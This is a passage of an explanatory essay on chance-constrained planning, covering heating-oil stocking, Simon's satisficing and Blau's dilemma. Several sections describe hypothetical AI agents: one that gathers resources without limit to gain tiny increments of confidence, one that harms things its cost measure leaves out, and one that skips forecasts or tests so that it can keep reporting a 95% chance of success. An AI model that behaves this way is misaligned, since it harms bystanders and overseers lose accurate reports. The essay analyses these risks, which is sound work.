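# Requiring a probability of success and minimizing the cost of reaching it

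## Fixing the chance of success and minimizing the cost

One established method of planning under uncertainty fixes the probability with which a plan must succeed and then looks for the cheapest plan that reaches it. An electricity company can use this method to decide how much generating capacity to run. Because demand may jump and a generator may break down, the company accepts a small probability that capacity will fall short of the peak, and it minimizes the expected cost of production within that limit. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2022), in *Chance-constrained optimization under limited distributional information*, find the same pattern in supply chains, where the limit applies to the probability of running out of stock, and in communications networks, where it applies to lost packets of data.

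Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, have studied such problems since the 1950s under the name chance-constrained programming, and AI planning researchers took up the idea in the 1990s. It also interests people who worry about what a capable AI agent might do if told only to succeed. They ask whether requiring a fixed probability of success at low cost would keep the agent from the extremes that maximizing success leads to, or whether the agent would instead go to extremes to minimize the cost, disregarding anything the cost leaves out.

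### Plans, probabilities and costs

A plan is a complete choice of what to do, including fallbacks. Its success probability, p, is the probability that it achieves its task under the planner's own model of the world, so p depends on what that model assumes. *Epsilon-Safe Planning* (Goldman and Boddy, 2013), which dates from about 1994, describes planners whose plans branch wherever an action has an uncertain outcome. In the simplest version, the planner multiplies the probabilities along each branch and adds the results for the branches that end at the goal. This calculation is correct only if the outcomes are independent of one another.

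Goldman and Boddy's running example is a skier who can drive to either of two resorts. The probability of a blizzard is 0.1. Each road is clear with probability 0.1 in a blizzard and 0.999 otherwise, or about 0.91 overall. The skier plans to try one road and take the other if the first is closed. If the planner treats the roads as independent, the probability of success, p, is 0.992. But a single blizzard can close both roads, and a model that includes the blizzard gives the same plan a p of only 0.919. A skier who requires at least 0.95 would accept the plan under the first model and reject it under the second, in which case Goldman and Boddy suggest flying to Switzerland.

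Among plans that are likely enough to succeed, the planner minimizes a cost, which may be money, fuel, weight, time, computation or side effects. *Approximation and Heuristic Algorithms for Probabilistic Physical Search on General Graphs* (Hazon, Gonen and Kleb, 2015) studies a buyer who travels from shop to shop looking for an item, learns each shop's price only on arrival, and pays for both the travel and the item from one budget. The paper minimizes that starting budget. Minimizing average spending is a different problem, because a buyer who finds the item in the first shop may have money left.

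A chance constraint is a requirement that some condition hold with at least a stated probability. When the condition is the success of the plan, the stated level is the required success probability, p\*, and the remainder, Δ = 1 − p\*, is the risk bound. The whole problem then fits on one line:

minimize cost(plan), subject to p(plan) ≥ p\*

Küçükyavuz and Jiang give 0.05 or less as the typical risk bound for cautious decision-makers. Requiring a plan to work in every possible outcome may be far too conservative, and sometimes no such plan exists. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues recall in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (1972) that the founders of the method wanted a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time".

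Many tasks consist of several conditions. A planner can put a separate chance constraint on each, or a joint chance constraint on all of them holding together, and the difference is easy to underrate. Küçükyavuz and Jiang offer a small example with two uncertain demands and nine possible scenarios. The planner chooses two quantities, x₁ and x₂, and pays their sum. The first demand must not exceed 2x₁ − x₂, and the second must not exceed x₁ + 2x₂. Their version requires both to hold together with probability 0.6. Solving the example under that requirement and two others gives these results:

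| Requirement | Least cost | Probability that the plan meets both demands |
|---|---|---|
| Each demand separately, with probability 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Both demands together, with probability 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Both demands in all nine scenarios | 1.35 | 1.00 |

With separate constraints at 0.6, the planner fails to meet at least one of the two demands more than half the time. The joint constraint fixes this for a little more money. Its cheapest plan fails with a probability of 0.34, always by falling short of the second demand, which is more expensive to cover. The constraint limits how often the plan may fail, but minimizing cost determines which demand goes unmet, and this matters to anyone who depends on the second.

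### Three ways to combine success and cost

Suppose an agent has four plans for one task.

| Plan | Success probability (p) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 2 |
| B | 0.95 | 5 |
| C | 0.99 | 20 |
| D | 0.9999 | 1,000,000 |

An agent that only maximizes p picks D. It does so even though D costs almost a million more than C and improves p by about one percentage point, because its instructions don't tell it to weigh the extra cost against the improvement.

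The usual remedy is to set a budget and maximize p among the plans that cost no more than that. Hazon and colleagues call this problem Max-Probability. With a budget of 10 the agent picks B, with a budget of 50 it picks C, and with a budget of a million it picks D again. Whatever the budget, the agent will use more of it for any increase in p, however small.

A success-constrained agent picks the cheapest plan whose success probability is at least p\*. Hazon and colleagues call this problem Min-Budget. If p\* is 0.95, plan A does not qualify, and the agent picks B, the cheapest plan that does. A larger bank balance does not change the choice.

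The two problems are duals because both rest on the same yes-or-no question, which is whether any plan costs at most a given amount and succeeds with at least a given probability. They are not equally tractable, though. For the travelling buyer, Hazon and colleagues found a method for Max-Probability whose result falls short of the best by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of shops, provided that the probabilities are not too small. For Min-Budget, they had a comparable guarantee only in a special case, and they proved that getting within a factor of 1.003553 of the least budget is hard in general. A real agent with a required probability may well settle for a low-cost plan that isn't the cheapest.

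A priced agent multiplies p by a fixed price, subtracts the cost, and picks the plan with the highest result. It has no budget and no required probability of success. At a price of 100, plan A scores 78, B scores 90, C scores 79 and D scores about minus a million, so the agent picks B. It would pick B at any price between 20 and 375. By 1972, Charnes and colleagues had also listed versions that minimize the variance of the cost, or the probability that the cost reaches a stated level.

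Goldman and Boddy grant that weighing everything on a single scale of utility is ideally the right approach. They require a probability of success instead because engineers of risky systems often consider such a scale infeasible or undesirable to write down, and specify a limit on the probability of failure over some period of use. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, object that most planners that weigh risk against reward attach a large penalty to failure, which cannot guarantee any particular bound on the probability of failure. The user who sets the penalty finds out the probability of success only afterwards. Setting a required probability avoids this problem, but the user then doesn't know in advance what meeting the requirement will cost.

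A requirement can also have no effect on the choice. It is binding when the chosen plan only just satisfies it and costs more because of it. This happens with p\* at 0.95, since plan B meets the requirement exactly and the agent would otherwise take A and save 3. With p\* at 0.75, the constraint is not binding, because the agent would pick A anyway. The distinction can be less clear when the list of plans is short. If p\* is 0.90, the agent still picks B, which exceeds the requirement by 0.05, but only because the list has nothing between A and B. Given a continuous range of plans whose cost rises with p, it would choose one with p at exactly 0.90. If the list included doing nothing, at a cost of zero, the requirement would be the agent's only reason to act.

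### The appeal for AI agents, and a doubt

An agent that maximizes the probability of completing even a small task always has a reason to use more resources. In *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates this with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. The broom scores 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, with no extra credit for a second cauldron. But the cauldron might leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so a broom that is 99.9% sure of success still gains by fetching another pail. If each shop Hazon's buyer could visit independently has an affordable item with probability 0.6, a plan to visit up to four shops succeeds with probability 0.974, a plan for ten reaches 0.9999, and no number of shops reaches 1. A buyer who maximizes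 the probability of success therefore plans to visit every shop within reach, while one who needs 0.95 at the least cost plans for four, however many more there are. *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of If Anyone Builds It's online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that an AI that is never certain it has reached its goal would prefer to use the universe's resources for tiny increments of confidence. People who take that prospect seriously have an interest in a design that lets an agent stop once success is probable enough.

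The threshold alone does not produce this result. *Mild optimization*, an article on the reference site Arbital, considers an agent that may carry out any plan scoring at least 0.95, and points out that a plan with a probability of 0.99999999 also qualifies. In the table, B, C and D all meet the requirement. Only minimizing the cost rules out C and D, so the safety of the design depends heavily on the cost.

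A success-constrained agent no longer maximizes p, but it still optimizes, because it makes the cost as low as it can. Arbital raises this problem for an agent that paints a car while minimizing its impact on everything else. The agent would try as hard as possible to drive the measured impact towards zero, and a measure with even a subtle flaw might fail under that much optimization. Such an agent prefers a cost of 4.999 to a cost of 5, just as the broom prefers a probability of 0.9999 to 0.999.

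The one real difference between the two is how much money is at stake. If the cost is money and cannot fall below zero, an agent holding plan B can save at most 5, whereas the agent that maximized the probability of success paid a million. This is reassuring about money but not about much else, because a plan can save one unit of counted cost by doing any amount of uncounted damage. Suppose a variant of plan B has the same probability of success but costs only 4 because it takes water from a neighbour's well. If the cost covers only the agent's own spending, the agent prefers the variant, whether the neighbour loses a bucket or the whole well. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general problem in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), warning that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables will often set the others, including some that people care about, to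 extreme values.

The cost measure can also leave out effort. *Can we just make it lazy?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a person who hates work and sees an easy way to create a much harder-working mind to do it all. If the cost includes only the agent's own effort, this kind of delegation has a low cost.

Engineers already face a more ordinary version of this pressure. Ono and colleagues point out that a plan that minimizes cost typically runs up against one or more of its constraints and leaves no margin for error, as when the shortest flight path passes close to a storm. Their chance constraint restores a margin, but only against the disturbances in the planner's model. When the chance constraint is binding, the agent has given up any probability of success beyond what the user required. If the model even slightly understates the risk, as the skier's did for the roads,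 the true probability of success is then below the required level.

Planners have used this design for heating oil, steel bars, spacecraft and language models, and how far the doubt applies in each case depends mainly on four things. The first is who set the required probability and why, since a figure like 0.95 may reflect a considered judgement about failure or just a convention. The second is exactly what the planner minimized. The third is whether the requirement was binding, because otherwise it didn't affect the choice of plan. The fourth is what the planner left out of the cost, which is usually the hardest to establish because it doesn't appear in the planner's figures.

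## Heating oil at Standard Oil and the link to satisficing

Chance-constrained programming began with a heating oil problem. In the 1950s, Standard Oil of New Jersey had to make and store oil before it knew how cold the winter would be. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) describes a scheduling problem in which the company had to divide production among refineries that also made other products, work within limited storage and maintain minimum supplies. Symonds worked for the company's affiliate Esso, while Charnes and Cooper were academics.

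### Planning for most winters

Charnes and colleagues recalled in 1972 that the first model was a game against nature. The company picks a schedule, nature is assumed to pick the weather that does the most damage to it, and the best schedule is the one whose worst case is least bad. The modellers limited what nature could do, but they still disliked the "clairvoyant malevolence" that the solution assumed, since weather is random and does not depend on the refinery's schedule.

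Company policy was another difficulty. As the major supplier of a product of national importance, Standard Oil aimed to meet all demand, but a cold enough winter would produce more demand than its resources could cover. The modellers found that this had already happened several times, and that only extraordinary measures outside the company's control had relieved the shortages. No schedule could meet demand with certainty, so the required probability of success had to be below 1. How far below depends on how much a shortage matters.

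In the model that replaced the game, the company decides how much oil to make and store in each period. The planner describes random demand with a joint probability distribution, then looks for the schedule with the lowest expected cost among those that meet demand with at least a stated probability.

A planner can let February's production depend on how cold January was, instead of fixing the whole winter's schedule in advance. This requires a decision rule that converts the weather so far into a production figure. In *Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes and Cooper (1959) made this into a general method for sequences of decisions. The planner first works out the best probability distributions for the decisions, then looks for a rule of a prescribed form, such as a linear one, that comes as close as possible to producing those distributions.

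When decisions are made in sequence, a required 95% probability of success can be either a total or a conditional chance constraint, a distinction Charnes and Kirby (1965) draw in *Some Special P-Models in Chance-Constrained Programming*. The planner calculates the probability for a total constraint once, before anything has happened, but recalculates it for a conditional constraint in each period, given what has happened so far. Suppose that one January in ten is severe. A rule that always meets February's demand after an ordinary January, but only half the time after a severe one, succeeds with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The rule satisfies a total constraint at 0.95 but violates a conditional constraint at the same level whenever January is severe.

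If a severe January makes February's demand more expensive to meet, a planner who minimizes cost under a total constraint has good reason to leave demand unmet that February, when people need the oil most. A conditional constraint prevents this. But Charnes and Kirby warn that after some histories there may be no decision that satisfies it, and better information can even raise the planner's cost under a conditional constraint.

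### The price of another nine

A computer can't minimize anything subject to "demand will probably not exceed supply" until someone turns that phrase into an ordinary inequality with no random quantities in it. Charnes and Cooper called such an inequality a deterministic equivalent. Hillier (1966), in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, sets out the usual derivation, which is short when there is one period and demand D follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The planner chooses a stock s and requires

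P(D ≤ s) ≥ p\*

Subtracting the mean from D and dividing by the standard deviation gives a standard normal variable. Writing Φ for the probability that such a variable falls below a given value, the requirement becomes

Φ((s − μ)/σ) ≥ p\*

Because Φ increases steadily, this is true exactly when (s − μ)/σ is at least z, the number for which Φ(z) = p\*. Rearranging gives

s ≥ μ + zσ

The company must stock at least μ + zσ, the mean demand plus a safety stock of z standard deviations. If every unit costs money, the cheapest acceptable stock is exactly that amount, so the constraint is binding.

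The table below assumes mean demand of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The middle column gives the resulting stock, and the right-hand column gives the stock for a planner who knows the mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution. Hillier covers that case with the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, which replaces z with √(p\*/(1 − p\*)).

| Required success probability | Stock if demand is normal | Stock that suffices for any distribution |
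|---|---|---|
| 90% | 119.2 | 145.0 |
| 95% | 124.7 | 165.4 |
| 99% | 134.9 | 249.2 |
| 99.9% | 146.4 | 574.1 |
| 99.99% | 155.8 | 1,599.9 |

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so that 99.9% is three nines. When demand is normally distributed, each further nine takes less extra stock than the one before: 15.7 units to go from 90% to 99%, then 11.5 and then 9.4. But each nine also adds only a tenth as much probability as the last, so the extra stock per percentage point rises from 1.7 units to 12.7 and then to 105. A planner who chooses 99.99% because it sounds safe therefore needs about 60 times as much extra stock per point for the last nine as for the step from 90% to 99%.

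Without the normal assumption, each additional nine in the required probability roughly triples the safety stock, so even the cost per nine rises steeply. Hillier notes that the Chebyshev figure allows for the worst possible distribution and usually greatly overstates the stock needed. Still, most of the difference between 146 and 574 units comes from an assumption about extreme winters, and a company has records of few of those.

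Smaller errors in the model also matter, especially when the required probability of success is high. If the true standard deviation is 20 instead of 15, the stock chosen for 95% fails 11% of the time, about twice as often as planned. The stock chosen for 99% fails four times as often as planned, and the stock chosen for 99.9% ten times as often.

The constraint also limits the probability of a shortage but not its size, so a shortage of one unit counts the same as a shortage of fifty. This is tolerable if demand is normally distributed, because when demand exceeds the 99% stock, it does so by only about 5 units on average. But if the distribution includes rare, extreme winters, the 1% of cases with a shortage could include a disastrous one. Unless the cost includes the harm from shortages, the planner has no reason to spend anything on making them smaller.

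Later planners of fuel supplies experimented with the required probability. *Supply, Storage, and Service Reliability Decisions by Gas Distribution Utilities* minimizes cost under chance constraints for the East Ohio Gas Company, then repeats the calculation with more storage, with lower reliability, and with commercial and industrial customers who can switch from gas to oil. Switching makes a failure less serious, which changing the required probability cannot do.

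When a decision affects the amount of uncertainty, the safety margin depends on the decision. One of Hillier's numerical examples has five yes-or-no decisions, which one can think of as projects. Each has an average cost of 10 with a variance of 10, and the budget averages 50 with a variance of 50. The budget covers all five on average, but Hillier sets the margin at two standard deviations, which for a normal distribution means a success probability of about 97.7%. With that margin, three projects need 30 + 2√80, or 47.9, which fits within 50. Four need 59.0, so the planner can choose only three.

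### Expected value, variance or the chance of reaching a target

The heating-oil planner minimizes expected cost, but other objectives are possible under the same constraints. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) consider three. The E model optimizes expected value, the V model minimizes variance, and the P model maximizes the probability of reaching a target. For linear decision rules, they show that each model has a deterministic equivalent that is a convex program, meaning that any solution better than those near it is the best overall.

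The three can disagree completely. Suppose a company has three plans with normally distributed profits:

| Plan | Average profit | Standard deviation | Chance of at least 6 | Chance of at least 8 | Chance of at least 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 12 | 6 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Moderate | 10 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| Cautious | 7 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The E model selects the bold plan and the V model selects the cautious one. The P model selects the cautious plan if the target is 6, the moderate plan if it is 8, and the bold plan if it is 14. When the target is ambitious, the P model selects a risky plan because it scores a near miss no better than a heavy loss.

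Charnes and Kirby explain that the P model was meant to reflect how individuals and firms often prefer a good chance of a modest result to a small chance of an excellent one. Maximizing expected value can lead to the opposite choice. They also point out that profit above the target doesn't count in a P model, so it will generally have many optimal decision rules, some more profitable than others.

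Charnes and Cooper offered the P model as a way to study satisficing, a word Herbert Simon coined for accepting an option that is good enough instead of seeking the best. Simon, an economist who also worked in psychology, was Cooper's colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology and commented on their paper. Both approaches have a target, and exceeding it earns no credit. But the P model also maximizes, which Simon was trying to avoid.

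### Simon's search for something good enough

Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, argues that the standard theory of rational choice demands calculations that people can't perform in any complicated situation. His alternative starts by simplifying the pay-off. A person selling a house might count any offer of at least $15,000 as satisfactory, with a pay-off of 1, and any lower offer as unsatisfactory, with a pay-off of 0.

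Simon considers the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 even though both are satisfactory. One of his answers is that the seller may never face that choice, because offers arrive one at a time and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Simon suggests that people who examine options in sequence take the first satisfactory one. For example, a chess player who finds a forced mate generally plays it without checking whether another move also forces mate.

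Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10²⁴ variations. In each of two test positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 variations when he looked for a clearly winning position and then for a move that leads to it.

This procedure uses no probabilities. Simon's rule is to look for an option whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory. In terms of chance constraints, this means requiring a success probability of 1, at least over the outcomes that the person has thought of. A P model instead maximizes the probability of reaching the target. If the pay-off is 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it, that probability equals the expected pay-off. So a P model maximizes the expected value of Simon's simple pay-off, and Simon lists maximizing expected value among the classical rules that are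 too demanding. The broom that keeps fetching water to be surer of a full cauldron also follows a P model.

Cost minimization under a chance constraint departs from Simon's satisficing at a different point. Like a satisficer, the planner accepts a sufficient probability of success, but then compares all the acceptable plans to find the cheapest. A passage in Simon's paper on linear programming, the standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, shows how to remove that comparison. If the planner turns the pay-off into one more constraint, any plan that satisfies all the constraints will do, even if a better one exists. A heating-oil planner who did this would set a limit on cost as well as a required probability of meeting demand, and would accept any schedule that met both.

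| | Search for the first acceptable option | P model | Least cost under a chance constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold applies to | the pay-off | the pay-off | the probability of success |
| Credit for exceeding the threshold | none | none | none |
| Quantity optimized | none | probability of reaching the target | cost |
| Needs a probability distribution | no | yes | yes |
| Search ends | at the first acceptable option | when no option has a higher probability | when no acceptable option costs less |

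The drawback of stopping early is that the result depends on where the search begins. In the earlier example of four plans, a satisficer who requires a 0.95 probability of success and happens to look first at D, the plan that costs a million, will accept it. If the same satisficer looks at the plans in order of cost, the first acceptable one is B, which cost minimization also selects. Simon admits that no theory predicts the order in which people examine their options in cases like the chess player's.

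Simon calls the threshold the aspiration level, and suggests that it rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. This helps ensure that the search ends. Neither the P model nor the chance constraint includes such a mechanism, although Charnes and Kirby allow the required probability in each period to depend on earlier events. If the required probability fell whenever success became expensive, it would be a poor guarantee for anyone relying on the oil.

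An appendix to the 1955 paper shows that a threshold can also be part of an optimal plan. The best acceptance price for a house on any day equals the expected sale price if the owner refuses that day's offers and sets the best acceptance prices from then on. Suppose the owner has four days to sell and gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. The best acceptance prices for the first three days are then about $16,950, $16,250 and $15,000, and on the fourth day the owner should accept any offer. Simon objects that working this out requires almost complete knowledge of future offers. A real seller starts high, watches the offers and adjusts. The planners at Standard Oil modelled demand with a probability distribution, so they were closer to the seller who knows the distribution of offers.

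Simon's 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, makes a similar case for animals, which he thought adapt well enough to satisfice but do not generally optimize. In the paper, a satisficing path lets an animal meet each of its needs at some specified level. The model is a search for scattered resources, and a later computer version, *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, illustrates how much vision and fairly direct movement matter when resources are rare. Such an animal needs no common scale for comparing food with water, whereas a cost-minimizing planner has to express everything that matters as either a constraint or part of one total cost.

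Simon (1978) uses "satisficing" more loosely in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*. He still defines it as ending the search at the first option that meets the aspiration level, but adds that decision-makers can also satisfice by finding the optimum for a simplified world. His example is a model of factory production that he developed with Holt, Modigliani and Muth. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which made the best rule easy to compute and meant that only expected sales affected it. Raising the standard deviation of sales from 15 to 40 therefore leaves the production decision unchanged, whereas under a 95% chance constraint it raises the required stock from 124.7 to 165.8.

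Under this looser definition, the heating-oil model is satisficing because its schedule is optimal only for a simplified version of the weather. But nearly every practical use of optimization also counts as satisficing under this definition, so we can't use the label to tell whether an agent will stop when it has done enough. The 1955 definition is useful for that purpose, and under it the P model and the cost minimizer each satisfice on one quantity and optimize another.

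### Later models with targets

Researchers later brought the P model into data envelopment analysis, which rates organizations by comparing what they use with what they produce. The method had classed organizations as efficient or inefficient. The new versions allowed inputs and outputs to be random and added "satisficing" as a third category.

Robust satisficing is a more recent family of models. The planner sets a target, such as an acceptable cost, and then minimizes fragility, which measures how quickly results can miss the target as the world departs from the planner's estimate. In *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021), that estimate is a probability distribution. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) applies the idea to an algorithm that learns as it goes. The algorithm picks the action with the lowest estimated fragility, and treats an action as infinitely fragile if it estimates that the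 action cannot reach the target even when the reference distribution is correct. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026), the planner starts from a single prediction and limits how far the actual result can miss the target for a given error in that prediction.

Suppose the heating oil company forecasts demand of 100 units and knows that demand can't exceed 150. Ordinary stock costs 1 per unit, emergency oil costs 5, and the company will accept a total cost of up to 130. If it stocks 100 units, the cost can exceed that target by as much as 4.4 for each unit of error in the forecast. Stocking 130 lowers that maximum to 2. The company can't stock more than 130 without missing the target even when the forecast is right, so it stocks 130.

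This approach addresses the weakness that the wrong standard deviation exposed, since the planner doesn't have to trust one distribution. But it optimizes as hard as the P model does. The company was willing to spend 130 and spends all of it on protection, much as an agent with a budget uses all of it to raise the probability of success.

The evidence on how well these models perform is mixed. *Robust Conic Satisficing* reports numerical studies by Long and colleagues in which the target-based solutions dominated those from ordinary robust optimization. In ordinary robust optimization, the planner fixes the size of the possible error in advance and prepares for the worst case within it. However, *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) constructs an example in which the only satisficing solution never has the best worst case, whatever size of error the planner prepares for.

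*Superiorization* (2022) stays closer to Simon's original idea and cites him in support. Its algorithm looks for a point that satisfies the constraints, with small changes to its steps that push the objective toward lower values but need not minimize it. A heating-oil planner working this way might stock 127 units when 124.7 would be enough. The extra 2.3 units would cost a little more, but the company would still meet demand with probability 0.95 if the true standard deviation were 16.4 instead of 15.

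## A stocking problem in which better information raises the cost

A planner who must succeed with a fixed probability can end up paying more after receiving a free forecast. In *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, Blau (1974) based an objection on this, which later writers called Blau's dilemma. Decision analysts define the value of information as the expected cost without it minus the expected cost with it. In Blau's example, sample information had a negative value, and perfect information had an even lower value.

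### A forecast with a negative value

Better information can raise the cost even in a stocking problem with only two possible levels of demand. Suppose demand is 10 units with probability 0.95 and 100 units with probability 0.05. Each unit stocked costs 1, and the planner must meet demand with probability at least 0.95. Without a forecast, the cheapest acceptable stock is 10 units, which falls short with probability 0.05, the most the requirement allows.

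Now suppose the planner gets a free, perfect forecast before ordering. If the requirement is a conditional constraint, it has to hold after each forecast. When the forecast is 100, a stock of 10 is certain to fail, so the planner has to buy 100. The expected cost is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 14.5, compared with 10 without the forecast, so the forecast has a value of −4.5.

A less accurate forecast can raise the cost by less. Suppose a warning comes before half of the cases of high demand and never before low demand. When no warning comes, the probability of high demand is about 0.026, and the planner can still stock 10. The expected cost is 12.25 and the value of the forecast is −2.25, which matches the order that Blau described.

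But a poor forecast can lead to a much higher expected cost than a perfect one. It might only move the probability of high demand from 5% to either 4.9% or 5.1%, with equal chances. At 5.1% the planner has to stock 100, so the expected cost rises to 55.

This result depends on starting at the limit of what the requirement allows. If the probability of high demand were 6%, the planner would have to stock 100 without a forecast, and a perfect forecast would cut the expected cost from 100 to 15.4.

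Free information normally can't hurt, on average, because a planner can ignore it and keep the old plan. The conditional constraint removes that option, since the old plan of stocking 10 is no longer acceptable once the forecast is 100.

For the extra 4.5, though, the planner now meets demand every time instead of 95% of the time. Without a forecast, meeting it every time would have cost 100. The customers are better off, and only the planner's cost has risen. That cost doesn't include the harm a shortage does to anyone.

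### Giving up on the hard case

If the requirement is a total constraint, the planner applies it once, to the whole policy, before the forecast arrives. Stocking 10 regardless of the forecast still meets the requirement, so the forecast can't raise the expected cost, and here it lowers that cost a little.

| | Stock when demand will be 10 | Stock when demand will be 100 | Expected cost | Probability of meeting demand |
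|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.95 |
| Perfect forecast, conditional constraint | 10 | 100 | 14.5 | 1.00 |
| Perfect forecast, total constraint | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.95 |

The saving comes entirely from stocking nothing when demand will be 100. Without the forecast, the planner would have stocked 10 and failed in that case anyway, and stock that doesn't meet demand doesn't count toward the required probability of success. The forecast therefore increases the customers' shortage from 90 units to 100. The planner with the forecast knows there will be a shortage when placing the order, whereas the planner without it was only risking one.

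A total constraint can also make an irrelevant signal valuable. If the required probability rises to 0.96 and the forecast is removed, a planner who must choose a single stock needs 100 units, at a cost of 100. A planner who may toss a weighted coin, whose outcome is unrelated to demand, can stock 100 units with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. This meets demand with probability 0.96 and lowers the expected cost to 28. Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, list such randomized solutions among the properties of chance-constrained programming that engineers may find unpalatable.

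A user who asks only for a 95% chance of success hasn't said whether the constraint is total or conditional. An agent that plans under a total constraint but recalculates with the same 95% whenever it learns something will behave as if the constraint were conditional.

### An agent that can choose whether to look

Under the conditional constraint, an agent that can decline the forecast will do so, and would pay up to 4.5 to avoid receiving it. It does this without intending to deceive anyone, because its instructions are to minimize cost while its own estimate of success is at least 95%, and avoiding information that might lower that estimate keeps the cost down. A user would see the agent skip tests and then accurately report that its plan has a 95% probability of success.

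*Information avoidance and overvaluation under epistemic constraints* (Pozzi, Malings and Minca, 2020) studies this behaviour in people who manage structures such as bridges. A regulation requires the manager to make repairs when the probability of failure exceeds a threshold. The manager bears only part of the harm from a collapse, and so would accept more risk than society does. *Information Avoidance and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (Li and Pozzi, 2021) extends the analysis to repeated decisions.

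The manager's interests can differ widely from society's. In an invented example, a repair costs 10 and removes all risk, while a collapse costs the manager 100 and society 1,000. A repair is then worthwhile for society when the probability of collapse exceeds 1%, but for the manager only when it exceeds 10%. The current estimate is 0.9%, and a free inspection would change it to 0.3% or 1.5%, with equal chances.

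| | Manager's expected loss | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 0.9 | 9 |
| Inspection, with a repair if the estimate is 1.5% | 5.15 | 6.5 |

The manager would pay up to 4.25 to avoid an inspection that benefits society by 2.5. Pozzi and colleagues discuss incentives and penalties that could counter this motive. They also describe an environmental clean-up project that took few field samples, to minimize the chance of contradicting a computer model that predicted success. The law can also encourage people to avoid information, since it usually punishes recklessness, which involves knowing about a risk, more severely than negligence.

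Rules other than chance constraints can also make better information raise the cost. *Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019) simulates a deteriorating structure that is always repaired when an inspection shows one particular level of damage. Perfect inspections raised the lifetime cost from 665.09 to 665.94. The increase is tiny but larger than the margin of error, and it could not have occurred under the best possible policy.

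Under the total constraint, the agent would instead pay up to 0.5 for the forecast, because it can use the forecast to choose which case to abandon. Over many rounds it would succeed 95% of the time, as the user asked, but it would have chosen every failure in advance. Users with easy cases would hardly notice. Anyone whose case is reliably hard would never get help, and an agent with better forecasts would be better at identifying those people.

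### The replies to Blau

Blau suggested a resolution to the dilemma, but Charnes and Cooper disputed the argument itself. In their first reply, *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975), they complained that Blau had hinted at wider objections about Bayesian and classical statistics without developing them.

Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, criticized the method more broadly, comparing it with stochastic programming with recourse. In a recourse model, the planner decides, sees what happens and then pays to correct any problem, for instance by buying emergency oil. A chance-constrained model can be mathematically equivalent to a recourse model without being economically equivalent, and they argued that much of the practical usefulness is lost in converting one to the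 other. They found little evidence that people who applied chance constraints took the necessary care, and they called the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique".

Charnes and Cooper answered in 1983, in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"*, that the critics had condemned the whole method based on one "very simple artificial example" and had analysed the example incorrectly. Hogan and colleagues (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, said that the response was tangential and left their conclusions intact.

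An error in one example would not have settled the matter, because anyone can check the arithmetic of the stocking problem. But the stocking problem is too narrow to justify rejecting every use of chance constraints. A planner who expects no further information before acting, such as one who places a single order for the winter, never faces the dilemma.

The argument then moved to whether a chance constraint is implicitly a utility function. If it were, information could never have a negative value. In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), Jagannathan attached a utility function to a chance-constrained problem and found that information then never had a negative value. LaValle's *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) compared the best attainable results under different assumptions about information. In a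 1987 response to Jagannathan, LaValle argued that adding the utility function produced a problem that was not equivalent to the original, so Blau's example still stood. Jagannathan did not concede and offered a counterexample to a result LaValle had relied on. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) used one of Jagannathan's own numerical examples to illustrate how difficult it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

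LaValle's conclusion seems right for the stocking problem, whether or not the proof holds. A planner who puts a cost on shortages can choose the same stock as a planner with a chance constraint and still value the forecast quite differently.

### Putting a cost on shortages

Suppose each unit left over costs 1 and each unit short costs 19. If the planner has s units and adds one more, the extra unit is wasted when demand is s or less, and saves 19 when demand is higher. Adding units is worthwhile until the two effects balance:

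1 × P(D ≤ s) = 19 × P(D > s)

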